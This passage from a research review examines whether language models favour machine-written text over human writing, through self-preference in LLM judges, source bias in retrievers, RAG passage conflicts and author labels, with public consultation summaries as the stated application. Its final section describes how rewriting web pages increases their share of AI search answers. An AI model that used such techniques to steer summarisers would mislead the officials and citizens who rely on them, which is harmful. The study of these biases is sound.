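A model might favour text by any language model (a shared preference for model text) or only its own text (self-preference). Officials could reduce the effect of self-preference by summarizing with a model that few respondents use, but switching models would do little about a shared preference.

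Because the same five models wrote and chose, the results of Laurito and colleagues can separate the two. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three five-by-five tables from 21,828 valid choices in the public data. Each cell holds the share of choices in which selector j picked the text by generator i over the human text. Żatuchin models that share as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

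Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much more or less attractive generator i's text is to all selectors, and bⱼ is how much selector j leans towards machine text in general. The γ term applies only when a model judges its own text, and eᵢⱼ is noise. If μ is 0.70, aᵢ is 0.10 and bⱼ is −0.05, the predicted value without γ is 0.75. If the values for models judging their own text are consistently about 0.05 above such predictions, as 0.80 would be here, then γ is about 0.05 and the models favour their own writing.

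Overall, models chose their own text over human text only slightly more often than they chose other models' text over human text. On products, they chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. This gap was 1.3 percentage points on products, −1.0 on abstracts and 5.4 on films, and 1.9 with the three pooled. To test whether chance could produce a pooled gap that large, Żatuchin reassigned which selector counted as "self" for each generator in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 gave a pooled gap at least as large (p = 0.14).

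The shared preference is far bigger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, against 36% for people.

Żatuchin estimates that the test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five percentage points, but it could easily have missed a premium of three points or less. An analyst who treated every choice as independent would have reported a highly significant premium. Żatuchin shows that this would be a mistake, because GPT-3.5's rate of choosing GPT-4's film summaries moved from 54% to 70% between runs of the same prompts, far more than sampling error can explain.

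Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in whether one text can suit every model. He discloses this, and anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts. The bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2023 and 2024.

Other designs find some favouritism within model families. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from four open-weight families never scored their own output. According to Żatuchin, they still favoured output from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Laurito and colleagues had only one pair of models from the same company, too few to test this. Żatuchin also found a large preference for a model's own text (+0.148) in a question-answering experiment by Tan and colleagues, but there the text also restates the answer the model would already give.

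### Self-recognition

Models may prefer their own writing because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models on small sets of examples to tell their own summaries from others, and varied the training task. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

That is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) points out that a model may regard a certain style as good, write in that style, and then rate it highly wherever it appears. The model's apparent recognition of its own text would then be a result of its preference for that style.

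More recent evidence is inconclusive. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. Self-preference was clearly stronger for outputs that a judge identified as its own, especially on a coding test. But a judge may be more likely to identify an answer as its own if it rates that answer highly, which would produce the same pattern. Żatuchin's review also cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

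The main problem with using self-recognition to explain bias in mixed records is that Llama, Mixtral and Qwen all preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human-written ones. Self-recognition could explain a small extra preference for a model's own text, but not this shared preference for GPT-4's.

### Perplexity

Familiarity is a better candidate. Perplexity, which many detectors of machine text rely on, can be computed for any text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) as

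PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token in light of the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's own output has low perplexity for that model almost by construction. Models train on much the same material, so one model's prose is likely to be fairly predictable to another.

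Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-percentage-point difference was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which showed a slight bias against their own answers.

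They then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the models they could test favoured the more predictable answer, four of the six more strongly than people did. Whether the predictable answer was the model's own made little difference for most of them. On this account, self-preference is a special case of a general preference for familiar text.

Wataoka and colleagues could not test the familiarity explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because OpenAI's models don't expose the probabilities that the calculation needs. They found the same tendency in extra tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Pombal and colleagues later found that familiarity did not fully explain self-preference. Even among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, self-preference remained clear on the coding test and slight on a test of health advice.

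Chatbot Arena also contains only answers by models, so that experiment did not test choices between machine and human text. Its result plausibly extends to human prose. If it does, a campaign's form letter or a trade association's boilerplate would benefit along with chatbots' text, and people who write in unexpected ways would be at a disadvantage.

### Real differences in quality

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should pick its own answers most of the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models on tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models showed more self-preference, but much of it was justified because their answers were right. Unjustified self-preference persisted mainly where the judge did badly at the task.

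Even that remainder may have little to do with the self. A model that can't solve a problem often can't spot the right solution either, so it will sometimes vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was inferior, swapped in another model's equally inferior answer, and measured how much the judge's vote changed:

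Δs = s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the answer over the same better alternative. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 39.1%. Only 6.8 points of that were left once they had subtracted its vote for other models' inferior answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the reported cases of self-preference stopped being statistically significant, and the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average.

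In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted a judge model as biased only to the extent that it favored its own answers more than a panel of three strong models did. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of a similarly sized Llama model 52.3% of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Smaller models favored their own answers more than the panel did, by 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion parameters.

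The direction of the bias varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 prompts and kept pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. For each judge, they measured how often it picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer in equally close pairs by other models. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three scored near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score at +0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at −0.229.

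The judges in Yang and colleagues' study include models from late 2025, about two years newer than the GPT-4 version that Laurito and colleagues tested. Several capable judges in the newer study strongly favoured their own output, so its results give little support to the idea that better models are automatically fairer.

These studies reasonably support the conclusion that self-preference is mostly an artefact. However, their controls can't detect a preference for machine-written text that models share, because they remove it from the calculation. Roytburg and colleagues subtract a judge's vote for another model's answer, so any general preference for machine prose cancels out. Yang and colleagues subtract general stylistic preferences deliberately. Chen and colleagues use three language models to judge quality, and those models may share the preference. A judge could score zero on all three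 measures and still prefer nearly any chatbot's letter to nearly any citizen's.

### Wording and style

If wording drives the preference, the preference should weaken as the two texts become more alike. Chen and colleagues found that one small Llama model's self-preference bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when a third model rewrote both answers in the same style.

The closest test of human against machine text uses summaries. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) an article and two summaries of it, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which was better. The 562 articles were news stories and how-to guides. The human summaries were all 95 to 105 words long, and the summarizing models were told to write about 100. A choice counted only if the judging model chose the same summary in both orders. The study collected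 more than 94,000 judgments.

Fang and colleagues scored how many words and phrases each machine summary shared with the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the judge models except the smallest picked the machine summary more often as the overlap fell. When the overlap was high, they mostly chose based on the order of the summaries, and they rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. Judges with 8 and 12 billion parameters preferred summaries by a model with 1 billion, which makes it less likely that they picked machine summaries for being better.

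It remains possible, because no people judged the same pairs. The overlap score also mixes wording with content. A machine summary may share few words with the human one because it phrases the same points differently or because it makes other points. To get pairs with high overlap, Fang and colleagues had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases intact, so those pairs match in both content and wording. The result could therefore reflect a preference for machine phrasing or for the points that machines select. These are different problems for a consultation, because a summarizer with the second preference would change which points officials hear about.

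Laurito and colleagues also raise the possibility that language models rate human prose lower when it carries signs of class, region or ethnicity, which machine prose seldom does. The apparent preference for machine text could then be partly social prejudice, which would penalize some human writers much more than others. Their data can't separate this prejudice from a preference for machine text itself, and averaging over all the human contributions in a record would hide the differences between writers.

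### Labels that name the author

In all the choice experiments so far, the judge saw only the text. Telling the judge who wrote each text has a strong effect, mostly in the opposite direction. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 exercises, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They paired these with GPT-4 versions and asked 556 people and 13 models which text better matched the named style.

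| What the judge was told | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| The true authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| The authors swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Models sometimes favored a text labeled as human-written even when it broke a rule that anyone can check. One exercise forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose that attempt 29% of the time when it was labeled as GPT-4's and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People, by contrast, chose it less often under the human label.

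The first row, without labels, is more relevant here than the labelled results, because contributions to a consultation seldom state how they were written. In that condition, the models had no preference for machine text. In a second study, with 14 models each judging texts by all 14, the blind rate was 54.5%, which is also close to even. The shared preference evidently depends on the human texts and on the question. Queneau and his translator are harder to beat than someone writing an online product listing, and "which better matches this style?" is a narrower question than "which would you recommend?"

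Names can also sway a model without any prose to judge. Lehr and colleagues asked models to attach good and bad words to the names of chatbots. GPT-4o attached the good words to "GPT" when used through its public website, but showed no preference through the API, where it had no instructions stating which model it was. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. This bias could matter if a consultation were about AI companies and the summarizer came from one of them, but the experiment did not test whether a model would favour chatbot-written text on other subjects, such as bus lanes.

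### The hiring study

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) ran the choice experiment closest to matched rewriting. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Several models rewrote the résumés, and each model then compared its own version of each résumé with the original.

The larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of their own version, after adjustment for measurable features such as length, tone and sentence structure. The bias is the rate at which a model picks its own version minus the rate at which it picks the human version. GPT-4o, with a bias of 82%, would therefore pick its own version about 91% of the time and the human version about 9%.

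According to the paper, the models replaced only the executive summary of each résumé, a paragraph of about 70 words on average, and left the work history, skills and education unchanged. In the pairwise test, the judges saw only two summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger one. An employer's model would normally read the whole document, most of which would be identical in both versions, so the advantage could well shrink.

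A second and possibly worse problem is that the human and machine paragraphs differ in content. The models wrote theirs after reading the entire résumé, while the applicants wrote theirs knowing that an employer would read the rest, and some wrote as few as three words. A judge that sees only the paragraphs will often find more qualifications in the model's, because the model copied them from the rest of the résumé. Adjusting for tone and sentence length doesn't fully remove this difference.

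Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge pairs of summaries, and the three models in that comparison still favoured their own version when people thought the human one was better. In a second test, the models only polished the applicant's existing paragraph, with instructions to keep the experience and qualifications unchanged. The preference was weaker but most models still showed it, and for some it remained above 90% before adjustment for quality. This test is the study's most relevant result for mixed records because it starts from a person's own words, and many respondents to a consultation would ask for the same kind of help.

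Preferences between models were much less consistent. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's paragraphs over its own about 70% of the time. When human judgments set the standard of quality, none of the three models showed a significant preference for its own text over another model's. The study's title is therefore somewhat misleading, because the study mostly documents a preference for machine text over human text, the same pattern Żatuchin found in the product data.

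Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. In each run, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés, which included a human-written and a machine-written version for each of five candidates. An unbiased model would choose two machine-written versions on average. Across 24 occupations, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. If those percentages compare the two selection rates as a ratio, machine-written versions took an average of 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. The paper uses the same phrase elsewhere for differences between selection rates, and if it does so here, their share would be higher.

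### From choosing to summarizing

The shortlist is the closest these experiments come to a summary, because several texts compete for limited space. But making a shortlist means choosing some texts over others, whereas a summarizer has to condense all of them.

A forced choice can make a small preference look large. A model that scored the machine version of every contribution at 7.1 out of 10 and the human version at 7.0 would choose the machine version 100% of the time. If a summarizer with the same scores divided its space in proportion to them, the machine versions would get 50.4%. The 89% in the product experiment therefore shows which version the models prefer on average, but it can't be used to calculate how much of a summary they would give to machine-written text.

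Matched texts may not compete in a summary, because a single sentence can report both, and the preference might then affect only the phrasing. These experiments also asked models to choose the better text or the one to recommend, which invites a judgement of merit. A request to summarise all the main concerns doesn't, though a model may still judge merit when it runs short of space.

Some summary tools use a model to choose text. Bertaglia and colleagues' dashboard shows one representative quotation for each topic, and the UK transport tool picks out rare "golden insights". If a language model makes those selections from a mixed record, the choice experiments are fairly directly relevant, but they are much less relevant to a tool that assigns every response to a theme and counts the responses in each.

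A preference for human-written text in these experiments also does not reliably show that a model's summaries will give that text due weight. A model asked which of two letters is more useful to a ministry might choose a dairy farmer's over a chatbot's every time, yet still summarize both as requests for flexibility.

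## Experiments on search and question answering with mixed sources

Question-answering systems come closer to summarizing than the choice experiments do, because a search component selects a handful of passages from a large collection and a language model then writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A summarizer that first searches a consultation record by topic works the same way. Machine-written text could gain an advantage at either the search stage or the writing stage. Researchers have mostly studied the two stages separately, and the results differ.

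### Source bias in search

Older search systems match words. BM25, which is still common, ranks a passage higher if it contains more of the query's words, and rare words count for more. Newer systems, called neural or dense retrievers, convert the query and every passage into embeddings and rank the passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Dai and colleagues reported that several neural retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias.

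In the standard test, experimenters take a collection of human-written passages and have a language model rewrite each one without changing its meaning. They put both versions into a single pool, called a parallel corpus. Each query then has two equally good answers, and the experimenters check which one ranks higher.

To measure this, they score each ranked list twice, first counting only the human versions as correct and then only the machine versions. The score, NDCG, gives a correct passage full credit in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, and so on down the list. If only first place counts, it is simply the percentage of queries with a correct passage at the top. Relative Δ is the gap between the two scores as a percentage of their average:

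Relative Δ = (NDCG_human − NDCG_machine) / [½ (NDCG_human + NDCG_machine)] × 100%

Negative values mean that the system favours machine text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the early tests with four retrievers. One of them, Contriever, answered 300 queries about scientific claims from a dataset called SciFact. It put the human version of a correct passage first 72 times and the machine version 93 times, and for the other 135 queries it put something irrelevant first. The scores are therefore 24 and 31, and Relative Δ is −7/27.5, or −25.5%. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of the scores, which would halve the result, but the tables use the average.)

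A split of 93 to 72 is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven about one time in eight. But the results went in the same direction for all four retrievers, on both SciFact and NQ320K, a much larger set of general-knowledge questions with 7,830 test queries.

### The role of training

All four retrievers had also been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search questions with passages marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested Contriever and three other retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO. The figures are Relative Δ for first place.

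| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before training, the retrievers had no common preference. Afterwards, seven of the eight figures were negative. Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently moves rankings towards machine text, which is a little stronger than the table supports, because three of the eight figures moved the other way. The three retrievers they trained themselves also became worse at search. The second AugTriever put a correct passage first for 47% of SciFact queries before training and only 9% afterwards, so its −71.4 is based on very few successes.

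Training data strongly affected which source the retrievers favoured. After training on the human-written passages of NQ320K, all four favoured human text, with Contriever at +96.4. After training on machine rewrites of the same passages, Contriever favoured machine text, at −49.7.

Stronger evidence comes from *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Its measure was simpler, the human share of the top five places minus the machine share, with higher places counting for more. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection. Their averages were all close to −0.10, so machine versions took about 55% of the weighted places and human versions 45%. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without labels had mixed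 preferences. When Huang and colleagues trained three of the latter on MS MARCO, preferences moved towards machine text in 34 of the 42 combinations of retriever and collection.

Their explanation starts from how this training works. The retriever receives a query, a relevant passage and some irrelevant ones, and the training adjusts its embeddings until the relevant passage scores higher. Any feature that separates the two groups helps, whether or not it has anything to do with the query. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest and a slightly more specific vocabulary. Machine rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two respects. The retriever may therefore learn a score of roughly this form:

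score(query, passage) ≈ match in meaning + bonus for polish

To test this, Huang and colleagues trained retrievers from the same starting model and varied only the irrelevant passages. One condition used passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries, which should have been about as polished as the relevant ones. The average preference in that condition was −0.023, compared with −0.097 under standard training and −0.109 when all the irrelevant passages came from the wider collection. The retrievers with the smaller preference were slightly worse at search. Changing the irrelevant passages also changes how hard they are to tell apart from the relevant ones. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to the bias, not its only cause.

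The bonus for polish is probably tiny. Across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score was between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl, who measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder, found that the more predictable passage of a pair got the higher score only about half the time. Perplexity is therefore a much weaker explanation here than for models acting as judges, though polish may include features that perplexity does not capture.

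In a parallel corpus, the two versions of a passage match the query almost equally well, so even a tiny bonus can decide which ranks higher. Real contributions rarely match a query so equally. A farmer's letter about calving and a chatbot's paragraph on flexibility differ far more in content than in polish, and the content would normally determine their order. The published figures show that the bias exists, but they probably exaggerate how often it would change the results of an official's search.

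Length is another possible explanation, because neural retrievers tend to favour short passages and the rewrites in these collections are mostly shorter than the originals. Huang and colleagues used a different model to produce rewrites that were 3% to 45% longer than the human passages. The bias shrank, from −0.099 to −0.039 on average for the retriever DRAGON, but the five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 comparisons. Length was not the only thing that changed, because the longer rewrites came from a different model. Chatbots tend to make consultation responses longer, so length may offset some of the bias in a real record.

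A search tool could favour machine text or human text depending on its embedding model, and an official who buys one seldom knows how that model was trained. On the 14 original collections, the general-purpose model GTE favoured machine text on 13, while BCE, another general-purpose model, favoured human text on 12.

### Word matching and the style of the query

Early studies also reported that word-matching systems such as BM25 favour human text. In an earlier paper, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, the same research group (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this preference depends on who writes the query. They had one model rewrite the documents in eight collections and another rewrite the queries. Four word-matching methods favoured human documents in almost every case when people had written the queries, but the preference weakened and often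 reversed when a model had rephrased them. Word matching may therefore not be a simple way to avoid source bias.

The reason is that these methods reward shared vocabulary. For one of the four, the 2025 study proves that the average score of a set of documents is at most

Σ P_Q(w) · log P_D(w)

where P_Q(w) is how often word w appears in queries and P_D(w) how often it appears in the documents. The sum is highest when the two sets of frequencies are the same. Suppose only two words matter, "afford" and "burden". People use them in a ratio of 70 to 30 and chatbots in a ratio of 30 to 70. If queries use them 80 to 20, human text gets 0.8·log 0.7 + 0.2·log 0.3, which is −0.53, and chatbot text gets −1.03. If queries use them 20 to 80, the two scores swap.

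The result also holds for text written from scratch rather than rewritten. In a collection of questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, human queries again favoured the human answers.

In a consultation, the person or system that writes the search terms therefore influences whose contributions appear. An official who types "can't afford it" will find more contributions from people who used those words. Many tools have a model write the queries, or search with theme labels that a model has reworded neutrally. A search for "disproportionate financial burden on small operators" would tend to find letters written by chatbots, even if the search method doesn't favor either kind of author.

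Huang and colleagues also criticise Relative Δ because it counts only passages labelled relevant. In their example, human documents take six of the top ten places, including the first two, but machine documents score higher because those in third and fourth place are labelled relevant and the first two are not. For a consultation, the share of top places each source takes is usually more useful, since nobody has labelled the contributions and anything the search returns may reach the summary.

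### Two findings about writing from mixed passages

Two studies from 2024 tested whether a model relies more on machine-written than human-written text when it writes from search results, and their findings seem to contradict each other.

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models factual questions, each with a Wikipedia passage and a background passage of about the same length that a model had written for the question. They kept only the questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer, and supplied the two passages in random order. On one dataset, GPT-4 answered 91% of the questions correctly when only the generated passage led to the right answer, and 18% when only the Wikipedia passage did.

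They summarised the preference as

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

where ρ_gen is the share of answers that match the generated passage and ρ_ret the share that match the retrieved one. In one test, GPT-3.5 followed the generated passage 67.8% of the time and the Wikipedia passage 12.9% of the time, which gives 0.68. Models also preferred passages by other models, though usually less strongly than their own. This fits the shared preference for model text in the product experiment.

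Some trust in the generated passages was reasonable, since GPT-4's own passage was the right one in 59% of the conflicts from that dataset. But GPT-4 hardly distinguished good passages from bad ones. Given both passages, it answered about 61% of the conflicts correctly, only slightly more than the 59% it would have got by always following the generated passage.

In the other study, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Chen, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite 1,000 human passages from each of two question sets, and made false versions by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. Each model then answered questions from a pair of passages. On the first question set, GPT-3.5 followed the true passage 70.3% of the time when that passage was human-written and the false one was its own, and 70.9% of the time when the true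 passage was its own and the false one was human-written. Swapping which passage was human-written changed the rate by less than one percentage point for both models on both question sets.

That is close to a null result, at least for factual questions. The order of the passages had a much bigger effect. In pairs where both passages were true or both false, GPT-3.5 chose the first one more than 70% of the time. When both passages were false, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed some self-preference, each choosing its own passage over the human one about 65% of the time on the first question set. Neither showed nearly as strong a preference when both passages were true.

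The result also depended on what the model was asked to rate. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate passages for overall quality, it gave its own false passages an average of 4.09 out of 5 and true human passages 4.00. When they asked how suitable each passage was for answering a particular question, it gave its own false passages 3.00 and the true human ones 3.27. Llama 2 still rated its own false passages higher on one of the question sets. Summarising respondents' concerns is closer to judging suitability for a question than to rating overall quality.

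### Why the findings differ

The two studies' results may differ because the generated passages in the first study restated answers the model would have given anyway. If a model would date a film to 1994, it will write a passage giving 1994, and may then favor that passage because it matches the model's own answer. The rewritten passages in the second study took their facts from human authors, so they had no such advantage.

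Tan and colleagues tested this explanation, and it accounts for little of their result. They asked the models each question without any passages, then kept only the questions for which the model's own answer, the generated passage's answer and the Wikipedia passage's answer all differed. The preference for generated passages barely changed. For GPT-3.5 with its own passages, DiffGR was 0.68 on these questions and 0.66 on the full set. The models gave the answer from memory less than 3% of the time.

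Two other differences matter more. The generated passages resembled the questions much more closely than the Wikipedia passages, and the preference was generally stronger where this gap was larger. The generated passages were also complete, while the Wikipedia passages were slices of about 100 words, often cut off mid-thought. When Tan and colleagues had the models write longer passages and then cut them to length, DiffGR for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.48 on one dataset but only from 0.64 to 0.57 on the other.

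Chen and colleagues report a small result in the same direction. They had the models write new passages from a question and its answer instead of rewriting human ones. GPT-3.5 chose these new passages 86% of the time on one question set and 75% on the other, although it had shown almost no preference for or against rewrites. Llama 2 chose them 38% and 57% of the time, and the test used just 100 passages. With those reservations, the two studies are compatible if models mainly favour text written to answer the question, and machine authorship matters mainly because chatbots write that way.

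In a mixed record, drafting with a chatbot may therefore have a different effect from polishing with one. A finished answer that a chatbot has tidied up is similar to a rewritten passage, which the second study suggests has little advantage. If a person instead pastes the consultation question into a chatbot and submits the reply, the text is self-contained and echoes the question's wording. When the summarizer's prompt contains the same question, that text may well have an advantage over a rambling answer with the relevant point in its third paragraph. The advantage would disappear, or even reverse, for long contributions that a tool cuts into pieces, and chatbots write many of the long ones. All the models in both studies date from 2023, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in current models.

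### Labels, names and languages

Asking a question-answering system to cite the documents it used also shows which ones it selected. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a question and a set of search results, usually ten, one of which contained the answer. They swapped human documents for machine rewrites and added labels, some of them false, naming a person or a language model as the author. The table gives the percentage of 500 general-knowledge questions for which each model cited the right document.

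| Model | Human text, no labels | Machine text, no labels | Human text, labelled human | Human text, labelled machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 65.0 |

In the last two columns, the text is identical and the other documents carry the opposite label. All three models cited the right document more often when it was labelled as human-written. The effect remained whether the documents were all human-written or all machine-written, so it comes from the labels. In the style exercises, Haverals and Martin found the same preference for text attributed to people. Labelling contributions by origin as a remedy could therefore introduce its own bias.

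The first two columns are more relevant to a consultation, where contributions seldom carry such labels. In the first, the right document is human-written and the rest are machine rewrites. In the second, it is the other way round. If models favoured machine text when writing from several documents, the second column should be higher, but it is equal or slightly lower. The rewriting may have blurred some answers, which would hide a small preference. Even so, this is one of the closest published approximations to matched rewriting with several competing documents, and it gives no sign that models favour the machine-written ones.

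Source names also strongly affect which texts models choose. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, But Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning, each attributed to a different news outlet, journal or online shop. The larger models had marked preferences and mostly agreed with one another, but the preferences depended on the subject. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision.

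Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from the left, the centre and the right. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, and an instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect. In a consultation, the name of a trade body or charity at the top of a submission is the equivalent of an outlet's name. A summarizer that gives more weight to familiar names will seem to favour machine text if organisations use chatbots more than individuals do. If individuals use them more, the same tendency could hide a real preference for machine text. Kim and colleagues found that a commenter's stated occupation changed the summary, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

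The language of a source also affects whether models cite it. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on citing the document that supported a given statement. The question and the other documents were always in English, and only the supporting document's language changed. All six models did best when it was in English. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Swahili. Google Translate produced the non-English versions, so some of the drop may come from poor translation.

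Ki and colleagues also report that models favour documents in the language of the question and sometimes cite irrelevant English documents. A multilingual consultation with an English prompt could therefore disadvantage people who write in other languages. Someone who had a chatbot translate the same answer into English would avoid that disadvantage, so the machine-written contribution would do better for a reason unrelated to its style.

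In AI search overviews, the short summaries shown above search results, a language model both selects sources and writes the text. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, found that these models consistently favor some sources in ways that relevance does not fully explain, and that rewriting a source's description can make it more likely to be chosen. The study used shopping queries and did not compare human with machine text.

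### From questions to consultations

A summarizer that reads a whole consultation record, in one prompt or in batches, has no search stage, so source bias cannot affect what it reads. The bias matters for tools that search the record by topic, and for dashboards that use embeddings to find a representative quotation for each theme. A dashboard's counts may draw on the whole record while its quotations still come disproportionately from machine-written responses.

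The question-answering experiments are harder to apply to consultation summaries, because a factual question has one right answer and a consultation question usually has none. A model has to choose between two passages that disagree about the year of a film's release, but a good summary reports both positions when respondents disagree about a reporting deadline. The large preference in Tan and colleagues' experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a summary would come from machine-written responses. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models followed the true passage most of the time, whoever had written it, and this protected human text. Summaries lack that protection, because there is usually no right answer to lead the model back to an important but clumsily written objection.

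The writing experiments were also smaller in scale. Models had between two and about ten passages and could safely ignore most of those that didn't contain the answer. A six-sentence summary of 2,500 answers has to leave out or merge contributions that are all relevant, and a model's success at citing the right document among ten may be a poor guide to how it would do that.

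## Experiments on what summarizers keep and drop

No published experiment has measured how much of a model's summary comes from human contributions and how much from machine-written ones. Researchers have instead tested single features that tend to differ between the two, such as polish, spelling, organization, how common an opinion is, and where a text appears in the prompt. Each result supports a prediction about machine-written contributions, but only for the feature tested.

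### Web pages rewritten for search engines

The closest work to the missing experiment comes from marketing. Some search engines now answer with a few paragraphs that cite web pages, and the owners of those pages want as much of the answer as they can get. The usual test comes from *GEO* (2023), which has a language model rewrite a page in a particular style and compares the page's share of the answer before and after. Its simplest measure counts the words in the sentences that cite the page. Another gives those words less weight the later they appear, so a page cited briefly at the top can score higher than one cited at length near the end. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) also uses a score that combines the two. In a consultation summary, all three would measure prominence.

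*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) includes a typical instruction for the model to improve transitions and readability without altering the core content, and to keep the structure and length roughly the same. People might well ask a chatbot for the same thing before submitting a consultation response, so the test is a form of matched rewriting.

*Think Before Writing* (2026) tried several such instructions on human-written pages, whose visibility in the answers started at 18.72%.

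| Instruction to the model | Change in visibility, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Improve fluency | +1.49 |
| Sound authoritative | +0.65 |
| Use technical terms | +0.42 |
| Make it easier to understand | +0.16 |
| Use unusual words | −2.38 |
| Add statistics | +2.33 |
| Add quotations | +1.25 |
| Cite sources | +1.11 |
| Add keywords | +0.72 |

The first five instructions change only tone, readability or vocabulary, and their average effect is +0.07 points. The rewrite with unusual words lost 2.38 points, which suggests that machine wording alone does not get a page more space. The next three instructions add evidence to the page and average +1.56 points. On these figures, what the model adds matters far more than whether a model did the writing.

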